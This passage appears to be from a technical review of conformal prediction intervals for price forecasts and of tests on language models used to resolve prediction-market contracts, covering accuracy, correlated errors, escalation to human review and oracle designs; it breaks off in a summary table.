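Adaptive conformal inference changes the intervals in response to recent misses. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which can differ from the target α, and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the price fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and a working rate that starts at 10%, a miss changes the working rate to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 5.5%, so the next interval is a 94.5% interval. A hit instead raises the working rate to 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 10.5%, so the next interval is slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel out one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 10%.

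If the stored errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, the miss widens the interval from 1.64% to 1.92% on each side, while the hit narrows it to 1.62%. A second miss in a row lowers the working rate to 1% and widens the interval to 2.58%. A third lowers the rate below zero, which makes the interval infinite.

This rule guarantees average coverage however the market behaves. Adding up all the updates gives

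misses − α × (number of forecasts) = (starting rate − final rate)/γ

The working rate can't fall below −4.5% in this example, because an infinite interval never misses and the rate then rises. Misses can therefore exceed the planned number by at most (0.10 + 0.045)/0.05 = 2.9. Over 250 days, an operator who planned for 25 misses would have at most 27. Like the calibration of the forecaster that knows nothing about events, this guarantee is not evidence of skill. Some of the coverage may come from infinite intervals, which are useless to a lender.

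A crash would expose this weakness if all the stored errors came from a calm period. If volatility tripled, even the interval after two misses would cover only about 61% of outcomes, and the next miss would make it infinite. The operator therefore needs to add new errors to the stored set as well as adjust the working rate. Forecasts of next-day prices produce these errors much sooner than most event contracts resolve.

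Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, compared the methods on simulated data. Their forecaster was a simple formula that predicted each value from earlier ones, not a language model. In the main test of distribution shift, they used 300 values to fit the formula, 300 to measure its errors and 300 to test the intervals. At the start of the test period, the average value jumped by one standard deviation of the random noise.

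After the jump, split conformal prediction covered about 84% of outcomes against a target of 90%. Using only the last 50 errors before the jump gave 81% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference stayed near 90%, as did a method that kept replacing old errors with new ones. In simulations without a jump, nearly all the methods reached about 90%, even when volatility was clustered, because the mix of calm and volatile conditions was similar in the test periods and the periods used to measure errors.

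Two of the results after the jump seem too good. With a step size of 0.001, the roughly 18 extra misses expected from split conformal prediction would lower the working rate only from 10% to about 8%, which doesn't seem enough to restore coverage. Coverage also stayed near 90% when the researchers gave more weight to recent errors, although they describe all of those errors as coming from before the jump. The software may have added newer errors during the test. It is still plausible that feedback helps in general, but the step size probably matters more than the reported results suggest.

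### Separate intervals for different market regimes

Adaptive conformal inference reacts only after it has started to miss. As Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, point out, it then has to cover too many outcomes later to bring the average back to the target. If an operator can predict a change of regime, the intervals can widen before the first miss. Their method works with statistical models that estimate which regime is active:

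1. Keep a separate set of past errors and a separate working miss rate for each regime.
2. Estimate the probability of each regime for the next period.
3. Calculate an interval for each regime from its own errors.
4. Starting with the most likely regime, add regimes until their probabilities total at least 90%, and combine their intervals.
5. After the outcome, draw a regime at random according to the estimated probabilities, and update its errors and miss rate.

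If the estimate is 95% calm and 5% stressed, the method uses only the calm interval. At 80% calm and 20% stressed, it includes both, so the interval widens while a crisis is still fairly unlikely. Sun and Yu report better coverage than existing methods on three simulated and three real datasets. The method keeps its long-run average guarantee even if the regime estimates are poor, but it reacts early only if they are good.

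Another approach gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) uses a weighted version of split conformal prediction with an adaptive miss rate. The method weights each past error by multiplying four factors: how recent the error is, how typical its conditions are of the current period, how close its inputs are to today's, and whether the regimes match.

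Suppose today has a 90% probability of being in a stressed regime. A past day with an 80% probability of stress gets a regime weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while one with a 5% probability gets 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. Before the other three weights are applied, the error from the first day therefore counts about five times as much as the error from the second.

Oancea tested this method with several forecasters, none described as a language model, on 48 economic and financial series. The method's lowest coverage on any series was 80.7%, compared with 75.0% for a rival method that gave narrower intervals. But testing each component separately showed that the combined weights accounted for only a small part of the improved reliability, so an operator might get most of the benefit from a simpler method.

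Modelling regimes doesn't guarantee the right coverage within each one. In *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025) combined a neural network that identifies regimes with adaptive conformal inference. Their intervals had 89% to 91% coverage on a simulated system, American unemployment and sleep measurements. They stress that their guarantee holds only on average across regimes, and that the intervals take a short time to adapt after a sudden change.

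### Good average coverage that hides failure in a crisis

Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, show that good average coverage can hide poor coverage in stressed markets. Their forecaster was a standard statistical model of volatility, not a language model. It predicted the gap between the next day's highest and lowest prices for 11 exchange-traded funds, and separately for 50 large stocks. They used adaptive conformal inference with the latest 250 errors to set 90% intervals for each day from 2012 to 2025.

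Coverage for the funds was 90.0% overall, but only 75.8% on the 156 stressed days, which were those that followed a VIX close of 30 or higher. It was 90.7% on the other 3,364 days. Coverage for the 50 stocks was similar, at 77.6% on stressed days. The failure is hard to see in the overall average because stressed days were only 4.4% of the total, so a 14-point shortfall on those days lowers the average by 0.6 points. The adaptive rule then offsets this with slightly wider intervals on calm days.

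The size of the failure is uncertain because those 156 days came from a few crises. For the funds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in coverage between stressed and other days ran from 4 to 28 percentage points. The 50 stocks add few independent tests because they went through the same crises.

Han and Lin attribute the problem to the method dropping errors from earlier crises. After a long calm period, the latest 250 errors may include none from a stressed market. They compared several ways of choosing which past errors to use. The table shows results for the funds on the stressed days.

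| Past errors used | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.087 |
| Fewer errors, all recent | 78.0% | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| Recent errors and a general sample of older ones | 77.1% | 0.027 | 0.086 |
| Recent errors and a sample of older ones from the same VIX range | 84.8% | 0.035 | 0.074 |
| Recent errors and all older ones from the same VIX range | 90.1% | 0.042 | 0.069 |

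Older errors helped much more when they came from similar market conditions. The second, third and fourth methods used the same number of errors, so the differences among them aren't due to sample size. Drawing errors from the same VIX range helped most in the first five days of a new crisis, before enough of the recent errors came from stressed days. But using all the older errors from the same range made intervals on stressed days about 62% wider.

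The limit of 250 errors was part of the experiment, and an operator has little reason to copy it. Fourteen years of daily forecasts for one asset produce only about 3,500 errors, which take up almost no storage. The operator can keep all of them, with the VIX level on each date, and check coverage separately for calm and stressed markets.

Errors from past crises are harder to measure for a language model than for a statistical model. With a statistical model, the operator can rerun the forecasts for 2008 or 2020 using only data available at the time. A language model may have learned about those crashes in training, which would make its errors in the rerun too small. A new version also has no record of forecasts made during past crises, and errors from an older version may not apply to it. As a stopgap, the operator could widen the language model's intervals in a crisis by the same proportion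 that a statistical model needs, but the language model's errors might grow faster.

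## Tests of language models that decide what happened

Researchers score forecasters against official outcomes, but a resolver produces the official outcome. In published tests, language models have ruled wrongly on from about one question in twenty to more than one in six, although the task looks easier than forecasting because the event is already over.

### From a rule to a ruling

Suppose a contract depends on whether Bitcoin was above $80,000 on 24 March 2025. The resolver reads the contract's rule, which should give the exact time and the price source. It then searches for evidence, such as a price record or a news report, and compares it with the rule. It rules yes or no and gives a confidence level. The operator can pay out the contract based on that ruling or escalate the case to a human.

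A resolver's 90% confidence is the chance that its own ruling is right, whichever way it ruled, whereas a forecaster's 90% is the chance of a future event. The resolver's remaining 10% reflects doubt about the evidence and the wording. For example, the search may have missed the decisive report, or an article may describe the wrong day. If the resolver is calibrated, about 10% of its rulings at 90% confidence are wrong. The version of ECE that compares confidence with accuracy therefore suits a resolver.

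A market's rules can change after it opens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traced 1,549 clarifications that market creators had added to rules on Polymarket. In 83% of the 1,711 links between a clarification and a request for a ruling, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome. A resolver that stored the rules at the time of the request would sometimes apply outdated text.

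A ruling can also be something other than yes or no. Some disputed outcomes go to a vote by holders of the crypto token UMA. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 3,323 of these votes. They found that 53.93% ended in "too early", which means the proposed answer was premature under the rules, and 2.05% ended in "unknown". A resolver that can answer only yes or no would have been wrong in every "too early" or "unknown" case, however good its evidence. Tests rarely reveal this problem because most use only questions that have already resolved to yes or no.

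### Chainlink's test on busy markets

Researchers at Chainlink, which is best known for supplying prices to blockchain programs, tested a resolver based on GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes (*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025). One part of the system rewrote each question with explicit dates, another collected whole web pages, and a third used those pages to decide the outcome and wrote out its reasoning.

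The resolver was right 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% on sport, 85.0% on crypto and 84.3% on politics. Its error rate was about fifty times as high on crypto and politics as on sport, so the overall figure depends on the mix of topics. If the remaining topics were about as hard as crypto and politics, sport made up just under a third of the test.

All the markets had more than $100,000 in trading volume. Events that attract so much money usually get plenty of news coverage, so the resolver might do worse on obscure ones. Kota also points out that the test didn't exclude events that GPT-4o could have known about from training. Vass and colleagues don't describe any limit on the dates of the web pages, so some may have been written long after the event, whereas a resolver in actual use has to rule soon after it. The test measured only accuracy, not calibration.

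Many of the resolver's mistakes were on questions about dates and counts, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether one economic announcement came before another. News articles seldom count tweets or list announcements in order, so the resolver had to put the answer together from reports written for other purposes. Vass and colleagues found that adding explicit dates to the question helped, but they don't say by how much.

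### Agreement with the official outcome

Disputed markets should be a harder test. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. Each model searched the web and answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted as its ruling.

| Model | Agreed with the official outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
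|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.6%) | 227 (87.6%) |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.2%) | 249 (96.1%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 (88.0%) | 248 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.4%) | 166 (64.1%) |
| GPT-4o search preview | 185 (71.4%) | 223 (86.1%) |

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer three times on 223 markets but agreed with the official outcome on only 185. At least 38 of its consistent answers, or 17%, were therefore wrong by the official outcome. An operator who treated three identical answers as nearly certain would have been overconfident.

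The models may also have done better because their searches revealed the outcome. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the official decision, but the searches could still have returned later pages.

Some of the disputed markets may have been easier to decide than they sound. In the record that Wen and colleagues give as typical, someone proposed an outcome, someone disputed it, a second proposal followed, and the market resolved. According to Nechepurenko, a first dispute can just reset the question and start a new request. Such a record can therefore mean that nobody challenged the second proposal and no vote took place. If the first proposal was only premature, the answer may have been obvious by the second.

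Official outcomes can be wrong, so a resolver that agrees with them isn't necessarily right. In March 2025, for example, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that it settled as yes although no qualifying agreement existed. A resolver that correctly ruled no would have counted as wrong in a test scored against official outcomes.

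DeepSeek agreed with 89.6% of the official outcomes in the sample, but if 5% of the official outcomes were wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6%. DeepSeek would be wrong on 5.4% of the markets if the 10.4% of outcomes it disagreed with included all the official errors, and on 15.4% if it agreed with every official error.

Some contracts have no clear correct answer to compare a model's answer with. One market, with over $200 million in volume, was on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers that only some people considered a suit, and the official answer was no. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship in which two players were declared winners but the contract allowed only one. Kalshi, whose outcomes Kota used, has had similar problems.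 *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) cites a contract on the "top-ranked" AI model whose rule didn't name a ranking. On such questions a resolver has to predict how the official decision-maker will read the rule, and high confidence is hard to justify.

Whether agreement with the official outcome or truth matters more depends on the user. A trader who wants to know which contracts will pay needs to predict the official outcome even when it is wrong, but a platform that wants to replace its voters with a language model gains little if the model repeats their mistakes.

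Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rule and dates alone. On 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, Claude was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek 54%, Qwen 47% and GPT-4o 40%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's result is too far below 50% to be chance, and reversing its answers would have given 60%, higher than Claude's score. A rule's text therefore seems to contain some information about disputes, although the models used it poorly.

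Even Claude's predictions would be little help in choosing which markets to send to a human. It flagged 34% of the disputed markets and about 20% of the undisputed ones. In practice, only about 1% of proposals are disputed (Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals). At that rate, fewer than 2% of the markets Claude flagged would be disputed.

### Kota's test of three models

Kota's thesis gives a better view of calibration because it records each model's confidence and whether the models agreed. It used 1,189 questions from Nel's forecasting benchmark, all from markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025. The system ran one web search per question and kept up to ten sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. It gave the same sources to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, and each had to answer yes or no. The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-5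 nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables.

Individually, the models answered 81.2% to 82.4% of the questions correctly. A majority vote was right on 82.9%, and a vote weighted by confidence on 83.4%. Always answering no would have been right on 59%. Kota describes the weighted vote's gain over the best single model as significant but reports no test of that comparison, and the gain amounts to 12 questions. The questions also came from only 703 separate markets. With one question per market, independent voting was right on 81.9%.

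Accuracy varied far more between topics than between methods. The table leaves out five topics with fewer than 20 questions each.

| Topic | Questions | Accuracy of the weighted vote | Questions on which the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 13.3% |
| Sport | 269 | 92.9% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| World | 29 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
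| Mentions of particular words | 52 | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 24.4% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 70.4% | 25.9% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 20.0% |

The figures for the smaller topics have a margin of error of about 12 points for crypto and 14 for companies, but the resolver was clearly much better on sport than on either. On companies it may have been no better than always answering yes, since 60% of the company questions in Nel's smaller sample resolved yes.

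### When missing evidence becomes a "no"

One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but all ten sources the search returned were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models ruled no, reasoning that a forecast doesn't prove the index rose above that level. They also had no evidence that it hadn't, because every source predated the period.

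Bayes' rule shows what a resolver should conclude when it finds no report of an event. Let π be the probability of the event before the search, and let r be the chance that the search would find a report if the event had happened. If the search never finds a false report, then

P(event happened, given no report) = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

If π is 41%, the share of yes outcomes in Kota's questions, and the search would find 90% of such events (r = 0.9), finding no report lowers the probability to 6.5%, and a confident no is reasonable. If the search would find only 30%, the probability is still 33%. When every source predates the event, r is close to zero and the search provides almost no information. The models seem to have answered as if r were close to one.

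Kota sorts the errors into several types, but in more than one of them the models took missing confirmation as evidence against the event. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. The sources listed other hosts and didn't mention him, so all three models ruled no. Kota calls this a retrieval failure. Another question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that a bill had become law, and all three models again ruled no. Kota calls this a shared bias.

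In another kind of error, a model misread a contract's rule. The contract depended on whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, but the model took "Star" to be a performer and ruled no. The other two models also ruled no, with the explanation that they had found no such word in the sources.

The correct answer was yes in all four examples. Four selected examples can't show a general bias towards no, and the thesis doesn't report errors separately for yes and no outcomes. If the bias is real, holders of yes contracts would bear most of the losses, and the resolver's error rate would rise whenever yes outcomes became more common. An operator should therefore measure accuracy separately for the two outcomes.

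Agents that can search repeatedly may avoid some of these errors. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to resolve 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the ones they disagreed on. An expert carefully resolved 100 of the questions and found four errors, which implies an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

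Better searching is only one possible reason for that result. The questions had already been filtered to keep only those the system judged very likely to be resolvable, and the agents ruled up to three months after the events. Even so, the agents tended not to annul questions when the evidence was insufficient. The expert found that 3 of the 100 questions should have been annulled, but the system annulled only one of those three. The three Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues say that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rule allowed their source. Kota proposes letting resolvers abstain when evidence is thin, which would also let them answer "too early".

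### Errors that the models share

A vote corrects mistakes only when most of the voters don't make them. If three models were each wrong 18% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong with probability

3 × 0.18² × 0.82 + 0.18³ ≈ 8.6%

and the vote would be right about 91% of the time. Kota's majority vote was right only 82.9% of the time, barely better than a single model. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases.

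All three models were wrong together on 114 of the 1,189 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 7. The 114 questions made up more than half of the vote's 203 errors, and no weighting of the votes could have corrected them because no model had chosen the right answer.

Kota attributes much of the correlation to ambiguous or missing evidence and to similarities between the models. The experiment can't separate these causes because every model received the same ten sources. Giving each model its own search would show how much of the correlation came from the shared sources. It would also protect against someone with a stake in the outcome planting a false article, which a shared search would pass to every model.

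The prompt also affected the answers of Bosse and colleagues' agents. Two agents with the same model and prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed on 100 or more with a third agent that used the same model but a different prompt. Three agents with the same prompt would have agreed more often and so looked more certain, without necessarily being more accurate.

### Did debate make the rulings worse?

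Kota also tested a debate among the models. Each model first answered alone, then received the other two models' answers and reasoning and could change its answer. The final majority was right on 76.1% of the questions, about seven percentage points below independent voting. Kota concludes that models that were confident in wrong answers led the others to change correct ones.

Too few answers changed to support this conclusion. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 first-round answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. Undoing each model's changes gives its approximate accuracy before the debate.

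| Model | In the independent test | In the debate test, before debating | After debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

In the debate test, the models were already five to seven points less accurate than in the independent test before any of them had read another's reasoning. When all three agreed, they were right on 88.34% of 978 questions in the independent test, but on only 80.24% of 1,002 questions in the first round of the debate test. If first-round agreement had been as reliable as in the independent test, the final accuracy of the debate would have been about 82.9%, the same as for an ordinary majority vote.

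Something other than debate must therefore have caused the drop. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent test, but the prompts in the thesis's appendix differ. The debate prompt included the instruction to decide "based only on the evidence provided", which may have discouraged reasonable inferences when the sources were incomplete. This is a guess, since the thesis doesn't test the prompts separately. Running the debate prompt without a second round would be a simple check.

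The experiment doesn't show that debate helps. The second round added to the cost and changed almost nothing. On the 58 questions where the models first disagreed and then converged, they were right 57% of the time, about as often as a split vote in the independent test. The second-round prompt strongly discouraged changes unless a model found a specific error, so a different prompt might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

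### When to ask a human

Although the models often made the same mistakes, their agreement and confidence helped identify doubtful rulings. Kota divided the questions by whether the three independent rulings agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Kota's figures, and the final one assumes a human review costs $50.

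| Rulings | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong rulings | Largest loss per error at which automation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 | About $2,350 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 | About $200 |
| Split vote | 211 | 57.82% | 89 | About $120 |

An operator who automated only the unanimous, high-confidence rulings would settle 47% of the questions without a human and get 12 of the 563 wrong. Automating every unanimous ruling would settle 82%, but errors would rise to 114.

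The models' stated confidence was useful for sorting rulings, but it can't be read as the probability that a ruling is right. On 46 split votes, the models' average confidence was above the median, yet their average accuracy couldn't exceed 67%, because at most two of the three models can be right when they disagree. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) found a similar pattern when DeepSeek-R1 checked medical claims. The model's more confident answers were more likely to be right, but its confidence didn't always match its accuracy. An operator can use stated confidence to rank cases but has to measure the error rate at each confidence level.

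The 97.87% figure may be too optimistic because Kota set the confidence threshold and measured the accuracy on the same questions. Splitting at the median involves less tuning than searching for the best threshold, so the bias may be small, but the rule still needs testing on later questions. Even without this bias, 12 errors in 563 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.1% to 3.7%.

To decide whether to automate a group of rulings, the operator compares the cost of a human review, c, with the expected cost of errors. If e is the share of automatic rulings that are wrong and L is the loss from a wrong ruling, automation pays when

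e × L < c

assuming that the human is always right. With an error rate of 12/563, or 2.13%, and a review cost of $50, the limit is 50/0.0213, or about $2,350. If a wrong ruling would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $213 per question, and the operator should pay for the review. The uncertainty about the error rate puts the limit anywhere from about $1,300 to $4,500.

The operator should apply this test to each group separately, because an acceptable average can include a group with a much higher error rate. Suppose a wrong ruling costs $400. Unanimous rulings overall have an error rate of 11.7%, so the expected loss is $47 per question, slightly less than the cost of a review. But in the group with lower confidence, the expected loss is $98, nearly twice the cost of a review, so automating that group loses money.

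Cheaper reviews make automation less attractive. Bosse and colleagues' expert averaged 13 minutes per question with AI assistance. At $60 an hour, that is $13 per review, which lowers the limit to about $610. But if reviewers are wrong on 1% of these cases, automation adds only 1.13 percentage points of error, which raises the limit to about $4,400 when reviews cost $50. The rule also leaves out delay, which favours automation when traders need their money back quickly.

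Many prediction markets far exceed all of these limits. The markets in Chainlink's test each had more than $100,000 in trading volume. Volume counts repeated trades, so it overstates the amount that a wrong ruling would pay to the wrong traders, but even a small fraction of it could exceed $2,350. At the error rate Kota measured, language models are therefore better suited to settling small contracts on their own and preparing evidence for human reviewers on large ones.

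### When the mix moves from sport to crypto

A change in the mix of topics affects a resolver's accuracy much as it affects a forecaster's calibration. The table applies the sport and crypto results from the two tests to different mixes of those topics.

| Sport | Crypto | Accuracy at Chainlink's rates | Accuracy at Kota's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 96.8% | 87.5% |
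| 50% | 50% | 92.4% | 79.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 87.9% | 71.5% |

If a platform went from 80% sport to 80% crypto, the share of wrong rulings would rise from 3% to 12% at Chainlink's rates and from 12% to 29% at Kota's. An operator can estimate the new error rate in advance by reweighting old results, as with other input shifts.

The same change could make an escalation rule unsafe. Kota doesn't report how accurate the unanimous, high-confidence rulings were on each topic, so suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the sport rulings and 8% of the crypto rulings were wrong. If 84% of the rulings are on sport, the average error rate is about 2.1%, close to the overall rate Kota measured. If sport and crypto are equally common, it rises to 4.5%, and the largest loss at which automation saves money falls from about $2,350 to $1,100. For crypto rulings alone, that limit is $625. A single confidence threshold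 for all topics would let through too many crypto errors, even if the sport rulings stayed reliable.

Some of the crypto errors are probably avoidable. Kota notes that a web search for Bitcoin's price at a particular time may return commentary or the price on a neighbouring day, whereas a price database could supply the exact figure. If the resolver sent such questions to a database and used the language model only where a rule needs interpretation, accuracy would fall less as the share of crypto questions rose. The questions left for the model would be harder on average, so its old error rates would no longer apply.

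## Oracles in use and the monitoring of their calibration

Kalshi uses a language model to check its staff's rulings. UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, has run one alongside the people who propose outcomes. Neither model's answer triggers a payout by itself. Some proposed designs would give a model more power. All of these systems need monitoring, because no one can tell from a model's answers alone whether its confidence is still justified.

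### Kalshi's assistant

Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own contracts with help from Harrison, an assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The Paypers, citing a June 2026 Bloomberg interview with co-founder Luana Lopes Lara, reports that one employee enters an outcome and a second determines it independently. Harrison then checks whether both match its own suggested answer. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, get a further review that can include the chief regulatory officer.

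The check is most useful when both employees make the same mistake. Suppose they agree on a wrong outcome for 0.5% of contracts, and Harrison is wrong on 5%, independently of them. Harrison would disagree with the employees on about 5.5% of contracts, and they would be wrong in roughly one of every eleven disagreements. It would catch 95% of their shared mistakes, but fewer if it failed on the same ambiguous contracts as they did, or if they saw its answer before deciding.

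Harrison also reviews draft contracts for ambiguous wording, which may prevent more trouble than checking the rulings. One Kalshi contract depended on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* explains that Kalshi ruled no because the executive pronounced it "Warner Brothers". A more accurate model wouldn't have helped, since everyone knew what the executive had said.

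### UMA's vote

On Polymarket, whoever proposes an outcome puts up a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, the market pays out. A first dispute starts a second round of proposals, and a second dispute leads to a vote by UMA token holders. According to Polymarket, a disputed ruling takes four to six days. Markets on whether a price will go up or down skip this process and use an average price from Chainlink.

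According to UMA's *FAQs*, token holders have 24 hours to submit a concealed vote and another 24 hours to reveal it. An outcome needs 65% of all staked tokens to win, and if none reaches that level, the vote moves to another round. Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake.

The penalty gives voters a reason to agree with the majority. UMA reasons that independent voters will expect each other to choose the true answer, so voting for it is the safest strategy. But a voter with $100,000 in tokens loses only about $100 by voting against the majority, and could gain far more from a bet on the same market. The Wall Street Journal, whose publisher has a data partnership with Polymarket, reported in May 2026 that at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome in nearly one in five disputes over the past year. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees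 UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, but some of them are large. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted 230 such contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. The 230 contracts had more than $1 billion in trading.

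Neither a lopsided vote nor three identical answers from a model mean that the result is almost certainly right. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a disputed ruling that won 98.6% of the voting power and still angered traders. Voters who are penalized for being in the minority have a reason to agree with the majority even when they are unsure.

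### UMA's truth bot

UMA (2025) announced an AI proposer called the Optimistic Truth Bot. One part of the bot chooses a method for each question, another searches the web or writes code to fetch data such as a price, and a third checks the result and can restart the process. In June 2025 the bot was posting recommendations on the social network X but not submitting them to the oracle.

Kota's thesis gives the bot's accuracy as both about 90% and about 78%, probably because UMA published several figures. The announcement's summary says "upwards of 90%", while the main text gives about 78% over more than 3,000 markets, or 95% excluding "too early" and 50:50 results. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) repeats the 78% and 95% figures and reports only about 60% for an earlier bot.

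The 78% and 95% figures differ mostly in how they count markets where the bot answered "too early". If the bot was right on 95% of the markets that UMA counted and on 78% of all markets, UMA must have left out at least 18% of them (1 − 0.78/0.95). Official rulings of "too early" can't account for that many omissions, because traders dispute fewer than 2% of proposals. In most of the omitted markets, therefore, the bot probably answered "too early" but the official outcome was yes or no. This fits UMA's statement that it designed the bot to avoid answers it couldn't defend.

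If so, the bot was right in 95% of the cases it answered, and in 78% of all cases if refusals are treated as errors. The first figure is more useful to an operator who can pass refusals to a person. Even 95% is well below the accuracy of UMA's most experienced human proposers, who were right 99.7% of the time over three months, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025).

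### Proposals to fix the model in advance

In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes choosing the AI judge before trading starts. The creator of a contract would record a model version, an exact prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain. Traders could inspect these before deciding whether to trade. When the contract ended, the recorded model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would determine who got paid.

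Hall argues that the model only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known faults. The price would then reflect the chance that the model rules yes, rather than the chance that the event happens. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model would rule yes 90% of the time if it happened and 3% of the time if it didn't. A yes contract is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 55 cents. A forecaster who correctly said 60% would look overconfident when scored against the official outcomes. A recalibration map fitted to those outcomes would adjust forecasts for the model's faults, which is useful for trading but not for estimating whether the event will happen.

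A fixed model also wouldn't solve all the problems Hall describes. One contract on the end of an American government shutdown depended on when a government website showed the shutdown as over. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website changed a day later, so traders who had correctly picked 12 November lost. A model that followed the contract's rule would have reached the same decision.

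Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes a fixed model with a vote as a safeguard. Token holders could overturn the model's answer only with a large majority, α. If the model is right, a dishonest group needs a share of α to overturn it. If the model is wrong, the group needs only a little more than 1 − α to stop honest voters from correcting it. With a model that is wrong with probability ε, Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

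(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

Each expression multiplies the probability of a situation by a measure of how easy the attack is. Vulnerability is lowest when the two expressions are equal, which happens at α = 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.0475. If bettors could influence the first answer, no threshold would guarantee a vulnerability below 0.5.

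Gensyn suggests using the model's stated confidence on each question to set the share of the vote needed to overturn its ruling, so an overconfident model would make the system less safe. At a stated confidence of 98%, overturning a ruling would take 98% of the vote, and a group with just over 2% could block any correction. If such rulings were wrong 15% of the time, the vulnerability would be 0.147 instead of the expected 0.02.

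The design also needs a stricter kind of calibration than usual, because the stated error rate must hold separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Suppose 41% of the correct answers are yes, and the model is wrong on 10% of those and 1.5% of the rest. Its average error rate is 5%, but someone who profits from a false no has twice the intended chance of finding the model wrong. Kota's examples, in which models treated missing evidence as a no, suggest this could happen.

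Gensyn says that language models can estimate their own accuracy well, but gives no data. Its comparison with UMA is approximate because Gensyn assumes that half the votes can overturn a proposal, while UMA requires 65% of staked tokens.

The table summarises the status of these systems and their developers' interests. UMA and Chainlink report accuracy, but none of these accounts includes calibration figures.

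| System | Status | Developer's interest | Performance reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's Harrison | Checks staff rulings | Kalshi runs the exchange | None |
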